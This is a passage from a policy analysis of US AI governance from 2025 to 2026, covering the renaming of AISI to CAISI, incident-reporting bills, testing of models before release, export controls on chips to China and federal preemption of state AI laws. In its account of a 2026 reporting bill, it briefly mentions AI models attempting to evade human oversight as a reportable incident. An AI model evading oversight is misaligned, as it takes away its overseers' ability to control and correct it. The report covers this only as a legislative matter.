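The weakness of this argument is that a voluntary federal standard does not stop a state from going further. AISI already existed when California's legislature passed SB 1047. A standard might still persuade legislators, and later events offer some support for that idea. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Center's associate director of AI policy, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that define frontier models by the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order.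 The federal definition therefore shaped state law even after Trump revoked the order, though Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. In March 2026, New York also rewrote its law to match California's, which suggests that states can reduce conflicts by copying one another.

Maldonado cited an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2030. She asked Congress to have the institute, by then renamed, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Applying such a definition would require testing models, and the tests would have to happen before release for the resulting safety duties to apply from the first day. Her proposal would therefore bring back some of the work that Omaar had wanted the institute to focus less on.

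### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside NIST and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American technology.

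Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the rebranding as a sign that the administration was putting innovation first, although the institute would still evaluate safety. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, emphasized that the core mission would continue.

The Center got part of what it had asked for. Lutnick preserved the institute and refocused it, and his preference for demonstrable risks resembles Omaar's objection to speculative ones. But he directed CAISI towards national security, whereas Omaar had wanted it to study how well AI works in settings such as health care. CAISI's tests of released Chinese models mainly compare their abilities and security, and don't assess them in context as she had described.

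In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (April 2026), Kertai and Castro described the change without praising or criticizing it. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kertai and Castro proposed that agencies and leading AI companies evaluate models together against realistic cyberattacks. They also proposed a one-time federal programme of $500 million in matching credits for using AI to find and fix flaws in critical systems. In May, technology companies opened their frontier models to federal national security tests, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

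### The incident-reporting bills

ITIF urged Congress to pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced with two colleagues in September 2024. The bill would have directed NIST to add AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database, but only to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. The House science committee approved it by voice vote five days after its introduction (CyberScoop, 2024). It went no further before that Congress ended in January 2025.

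Ross returned with the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026) would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and either create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. A flaw would count even if nobody had exploited it or been harmed by it. For incidents, NIST would again only bring experts together to consider a reporting process and judge whether it was worth the cost. The bill would create something close to Castro's vulnerability database but postpone the incident database.

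Two other House proposals from 2026 would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give AI companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS, these include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so, unlike Castro's proposal, the bill would not depend on tangible harm. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June.

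The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also write CAISI into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

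The Center largely supported the draft. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) called transparency requirements for the most powerful systems and audits by licensed verifiers "the right building blocks", but she wanted stronger independent reviews and a compute threshold that changes over time. The transparency and audit requirements would apply to developers whatever their customers did, a notable departure from Castro's 2024 position that government should regulate high-risk uses of AI and leave development alone.

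### Government access before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three weeks before Moran introduced his bill. The order shifted federal testing further towards models that have not yet been released. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

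Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later. Participation is voluntary, and Trump wrote that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

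This is nearly the opposite of what Omaar recommended in 2025. The tests come before release and cover only cyber abilities, and the NSA leads them, with NIST in a consulting role. Still, her 2024 distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks gives some support to testing cyber abilities early, because testers don't need to know who will use a model to establish whether it can break into a system.

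Trump also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities, which AI can help find. Castro's proposed vulnerability database is similar but would catalogue weaknesses in AI models themselves.

Maldonado welcomed the order the same day in the Center for Data Innovation's *New Executive Order Takes Constructive Approach to AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). She praised its support for cyber defence, its partnerships with developers and its rejection of mandatory licensing, but did not mention access before release. Her priorities matched those of Castro, who told the publication Inside AI Policy in May that companies should use AI to defend against the cyber threat (ITIF, 2026).

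In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout also welcomed the rejection of licensing. But he warned that voluntary review based on classified benchmarks could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement de facto licensing. Export controls are a separate power, so the episode does not show that the order itself was coercive, but it does give AI companies a strong reason to volunteer for review.

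The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Agencies can share test results with developers and researchers where they consider it appropriate. The order does not provide for sharing results with state legislators, whom Omaar had hoped to influence with better evidence.

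## The 2025 AI Action Plan: what ITIF asked for and what it got

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. He objected in particular to the duty to share safety test results with the government, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Three days later he ordered a new AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) asking the public what the plan should include, with replies due by 15 March. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that collected the replies, lists 10,068 of them.

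On 14 March, Omaar filed the Center's reply with the administration that had just revoked Biden's order. She described the order as "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation", though in 2023 she had welcomed its provisions on adoption. This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since she still acknowledged in 2025 that the order had told agencies to use AI.

### Adoption and "structural transformation"

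Omaar wanted fast AI adoption across the economy to be central to the plan. Her model was Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, under which the government looks for promising uses of AI, tries them in public services and expands those that work. US agencies would work with industry to write an adoption strategy for each sector and would set "grand challenges", such as one for factory robots. The National AI Initiative Office, which dates from Trump's first term, would lead the work if it had enough staff and money. These proposals are more concrete than her 2023 complaint about adoption, but they still have no budget.

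Her evidence from abroad was weaker. She cited a Xiaomi phone factory in China that runs around the clock without human workers as an example of what active policy can achieve. One factory shows what the technology can do, but not that government policy was responsible.

Omaar's second priority was what she called AI for structural transformation. She argued that the systems that deliver scientific discoveries matter as much as the discoveries themselves, which attract most of the enthusiasm about AI in science. Even without a new drug or a better weather model, she said, AI could improve those systems by allocating hospital beds or planning disaster relief.

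Omaar illustrated this with Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle and went to a nursing home for rehabilitation. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to decide how long to cover his care and allegedly stopped paying too soon. She thought it unacceptable to ignore such a system but also wrong to abandon AI, since nearly a third of US health spending goes to administration. She wanted the government to fund research into fixing these systems.

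One technique she recommended, INVASE, trains a neural network to identify the patient details that seem to have driven a model's decision, such as age or injury severity. A second network checks how well those details account for the model's output. This can show that a model relied on something irrelevant. But it can't settle whether an insurer should use a predicted average recovery time to limit one patient's care, because that is a decision about coverage.

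Omaar also argued that the market would not improve such systems by itself. Her example suggests a narrower problem. UnitedHealthcare had enough incentive to adopt AI, but its incentive to limit spending may have differed from Lokken's interest in staying until he recovered, and research funding alone would not change that.

### Data, contracts and Africa

The filing's most ambitious proposal was a National Data Foundation, modelled on the National Science Foundation. It would pay for new datasets in fields such as health care and manufacturing, make federal data machine-readable, and develop ways of sharing sensitive data without exposing it. Omaar contrasted it with Britain's planned National Data Library, which would organize data that public bodies already hold. She thought the United States often lacked suitable data.

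On procurement, Omaar repeated the Center's 2024 request for voluntary standard contract terms. She also applied the Center's complaint about Virginia and New York, which was originally about office automation software, to federal AI contracts in general, but gave no new evidence.

Omaar's final priority was Africa, where she thought the United States was losing to China. China signed an AI cooperation agreement with the African Union in April 2024, while the United States had offered mostly statements. She proposed economic partnerships like those the United States has with India. She also proposed continued support for open models, because many African developers already preferred models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

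### More export controls or fewer?

Omaar argued that export controls were failing but also asked for more of them. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to limit China's ability to train leading models. Omaar observed that progress increasingly depended on inference, which means running a model after training. Inference needs less raw computing power and more efficient use of memory, so older or weaker chips remain useful. Chinese companies had stockpiled such chips and could still buy the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, while American chipmakers were losing customers.

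Much of this followed Castro's *Reevaluating US AI Strategy Against China* (2025). Castro wanted to keep targeted restrictions even if they served "more as hurdles than roadblocks", but he thought Washington should mainly expand American companies' share of the world market and demand access to China's. He also doubted that the first country to build self-improving AI would gain a lasting military lead, partly because the best models still lacked reasoning and complex planning. In April 2026, the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview showed that this view of the best models was already out of date.

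Omaar also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, to restrict chip components and packaging materials, and to cover any technology that uses American intellectual property, wherever it is made. Castro's article does not include this request. Omaar pointed out that China still obtained high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan, and that some restricted equipment arrived through countries such as Malaysia.

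The two positions can be partly reconciled. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025), ITIF opposed broad bans on chips but supported restrictions by the United States and its allies on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, writing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". On this view, American companies should sell China finished chips, which earn money and keep customers dependent, but withhold the machines that would let China make its own. Restricting memory would also answer Omaar's point about inference.

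But Omaar did not describe that policy. She treated China's access to the H20 as evidence that the controls were not working, and cited a ChinaTalk article, "Ban the H20". Four months later the Center welcomed the chip's return to the Chinese market. Her proposal on intellectual property was also much broader than a control on critical machines. It would give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American designs and so cause the loss of customers she warned about.

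ITIF's distinction also has a weakness. If banning chips encourages China to build its own, banning tools should encourage it to build its own tools. ITIF accepted that the equipment controls cost toolmakers sales and that China might get around them over time, but it considered the machines a significant chokepoint in the near term. Its case therefore depends on tools being harder to replace than chips, and would weaken as Chinese toolmakers improved.

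### What the plan contained

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The table compares the Center's seven requests with the plan's text as copied in AGORA's online archive of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| The Center's request | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption strategies by sector, led by a stronger National AI Initiative Office | Places to test AI under relaxed rules; standards work in health care, energy and agriculture; no role for the office | Partly adopted |
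| AI to modernize health care, disaster response and supply chains | Pilots in public services; testbeds for health care delivery; no programme for disaster response | Partly adopted |
| More exports, tighter controls on chip inputs, reciprocal market access | Export packages; controls on parts of chipmaking machines; stronger enforcement; nothing on reciprocal access | Partly adopted |
| A National Data Foundation | Data quality standards and secure access to federal data; no new institution | Absent, though some of its functions appear |
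| Voluntary standard contract terms | A shared procurement toolbox; no standard terms | Partly adopted |
| Post-deployment evaluation, incident and vulnerability databases, open-source testing tools | Real-world testbeds and sharing of known vulnerabilities; neither database | Partly adopted |
| Partnerships in Africa and support for open models | Support for open models; no mention of Africa | Open models adopted, Africa absent |

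The plan came closest to ITIF's requests on open models. The administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised a supportive environment. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers noted that the plan arguably left room for NTIA's 2024 view that restrictions might one day be appropriate.

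The administration kept CAISI focused on national security and asked it to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan's data provisions included an online portal for restricted federal data and a requirement that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use.

The administration wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. It also proposed verifying the location of advanced chips and pressing allies to match US export controls, using tariffs if necessary. This combination of promotion and restriction resembles Omaar's filing, but the resemblance is poor evidence that she influenced the plan. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that the plan incorporated many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses.

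The plan does not bind agencies by itself. According to *AI in every home*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), agencies are bound by three executive orders issued with the plan, within the limits of presidential power. The orders cover data centre permits, AI exports and what Trump called "woke AI" in government.

### Praise with a condition

In her statement *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, Omaar praised the plan's breadth. She thought it rightly combined new infrastructure, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American technology. But she warned that Americans would support these efforts only if they saw "tangible improvements" in their lives, such as lower energy bills, better health care, faster disaster response and more efficient public services. The White House quoted the Center in its list of endorsements, archived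 by The American Presidency Project. The list also includes the chip designer Arm and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives.

Omaar did not mention some of the plan's most contentious instructions. NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which she had recommended to companies in 2023. Agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". Withers objected in the CNAS collection that people disagree about what counts as bias, and that training data often gives a model leanings its developer did not choose. An agency would struggle to tell whether a developer had introduced a leaning deliberately.

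Vivek Chilukuri, also at CNAS, saw a conflict between seeking global "dominance" and persuading allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worried about depending on US cloud providers. The administration's June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models gave some support to this concern by cutting off foreign users, including those in allied countries. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the episode damaged the effort to export American AI at a time when other countries increasingly wanted their own.

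### Selling chips to China

ITIF gradually got much of what it wanted on finished chips. It had criticized a Biden rule of January 2025 that capped chip sales to about 120 countries, and the Commerce Department formally dropped the rule in May, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that spring but allowed them again in July. Castro (2025) called the reversal "a welcome course correction" in *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

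ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported allowing the sales but opposed the 25 percent fee on them. ITIF argued that the sales would pay for American research and keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which is hard to leave. It also thought China had spare computing capacity and did not need the chips to compete. Nvidia, which stood to earn revenue from the sales, is an ITIF donor.

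Some of these arguments weaken each other. If Chinese companies have more computing power than they can use, the strong demand for the H200 that ITIF also described is harder to explain. The spare capacity might be in older data centres, because a developer could have idle weak chips and still want better ones. But then the new chips would add something useful to China's AI industry.

ITIF also reported that Beijing barred Chinese firms in September from buying Nvidia chips, a month after Washington approved H20 sales. ITIF took this as proof that American bans had served China's aim of building up its own suppliers. The Chinese ban equally suggests that Beijing will protect those suppliers whatever Washington allows, in which case Washington cannot rely on sales to keep China dependent. ITIF's answer was to press for market access in trade talks.

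The two sides also disagree about how fast Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is catching up. In May 2025 ITIF cited analysts who expected Huawei's next chips to match Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith said Huawei's newest chip was still behind the H100 and Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times ahead of Huawei's. ITIF had argued in December that such comparisons leave out Huawei's strategy of linking many weaker chips, such as 384 in one system that competes with a 72-chip Nvidia system. But that strategy requires making far more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

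The same analysis warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The actual number may be much lower. CNAS (2026) estimated that the January rule permitting exports could give China the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration licensed every type of chip the rule allows.

*Decoupling Risks*, an ITIF report (Long, 2025), estimated that US firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year of a complete break with China, a hypothetical case far beyond the existing controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies and found no substantial evidence so far of the harm to innovation that ITIF warned about.

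### Overriding state AI laws

In March 2025, Omaar hoped that good federal standards would discourage conflicting state laws. Castro soon supported a stronger remedy, preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 that year to remove one version, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Action Plan then proposed limits on some federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. Chilukuri saw this as an attempt to achieve a similar effect with money.

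Trump went further in an executive order of 11 December 2025. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains that the order does not itself preempt state laws, so it pressures states indirectly through federal agencies and funding conditions. The next month, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

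In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) called the order "prudent and justified" while Congress failed to act. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on a national market, so conflicting state rules raise costs and weaken American companies. He accepted that only Congress could settle the matter, and valued the order partly for the pressure it put on Congress.

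Castro also praised the order for leaving child safety and state procurement to the states, but the exemptions are narrower than he suggested. Isabel Arroyo's summary for the legal site Lawfare shows that they apply only to the laws the president's advisers may ask Congress to preempt. The Center for American Progress's *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argued that the order therefore broke the administration's promise to spare child safety laws, and called the order an unlawful intrusion on states' rights.

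Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, made a more practical objection in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. He was open to preemption but wanted Congress to pair it with federal rules that build on what states had learned and on areas of agreement, such as published descriptions of models. He expected the order to bring lawsuits and deepen public distrust of AI, which would slow the adoption the Center wants.

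The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), they would preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws, rely on existing regulators and leave the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) welcomed all three proposals and warned of "fifty different legal regimes". He wanted a light national framework that would still let states enforce general laws, such as fraud laws.

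The risk of fifty different state regimes is real but has not yet materialized, and Castro gave no estimate of what the existing laws cost. The main state laws on frontier models had already begun to converge. Companies could face more conflict between state laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots, where the uses of AI differ more. In those areas, AI can also harm people in ways that a federal law on the most powerful models would not address.

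Civil rights groups raised this problem in June, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause in the draft. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that leaving out civil rights would expose people to discrimination in jobs, housing and health care. More than 200 lawmakers of both parties from 42 states signed a letter opposing any preemption.

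On behalf of the Center, Maldonado supported a federal standard but asked the sponsors to consider states' concerns when deciding how broad preemption should be and how long it should last. This was more accommodating than Castro's statements and closer to the bargain Mehta had proposed. Agreement was still not close. That spring, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had described knocking down state laws as "a distant goal" for the administration.

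### Have Americans seen the gains?

Omaar's condition for public support is easier to check than most of the Center's claims because she named the improvements people should notice. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and tracked them to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work on nine was in progress, and the reviewers could not verify the other 33 from the public record.

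Most of that progress was guidance, funding announcements and new programmes. The National Science Foundation had funded testbeds in areas including agriculture and disaster response, and agencies had new ways to buy AI. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. The export programme had drawn 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly chosen any. The plan had also called for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Those measurements would be directly relevant to Omaar's condition, but the Wilson Center's review reports none.

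Energy bills are the hardest part of her test. The plan speeds up the construction of data centres, which add to electricity demand as soon as they open, while new power lines and plants take years to build. The Wilson Center found funding and regulatory proceedings for the grid but no new capacity it could attribute to the plan. It blamed this mainly on how hard it has become to build infrastructure in the United States.

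GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reported in 2026 that only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, that more voters feared for their jobs, and that many blamed data centres for higher energy costs. Another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* described candidates from both parties campaigning on paychecks and power bills, including Tom Leonard, a Michigan Republican who wanted a one-year moratorium on data centres. This early evidence fits Omaar's expectation that support would depend on visible benefits, but it does not show that better health care or public services would have overcome fears about jobs.
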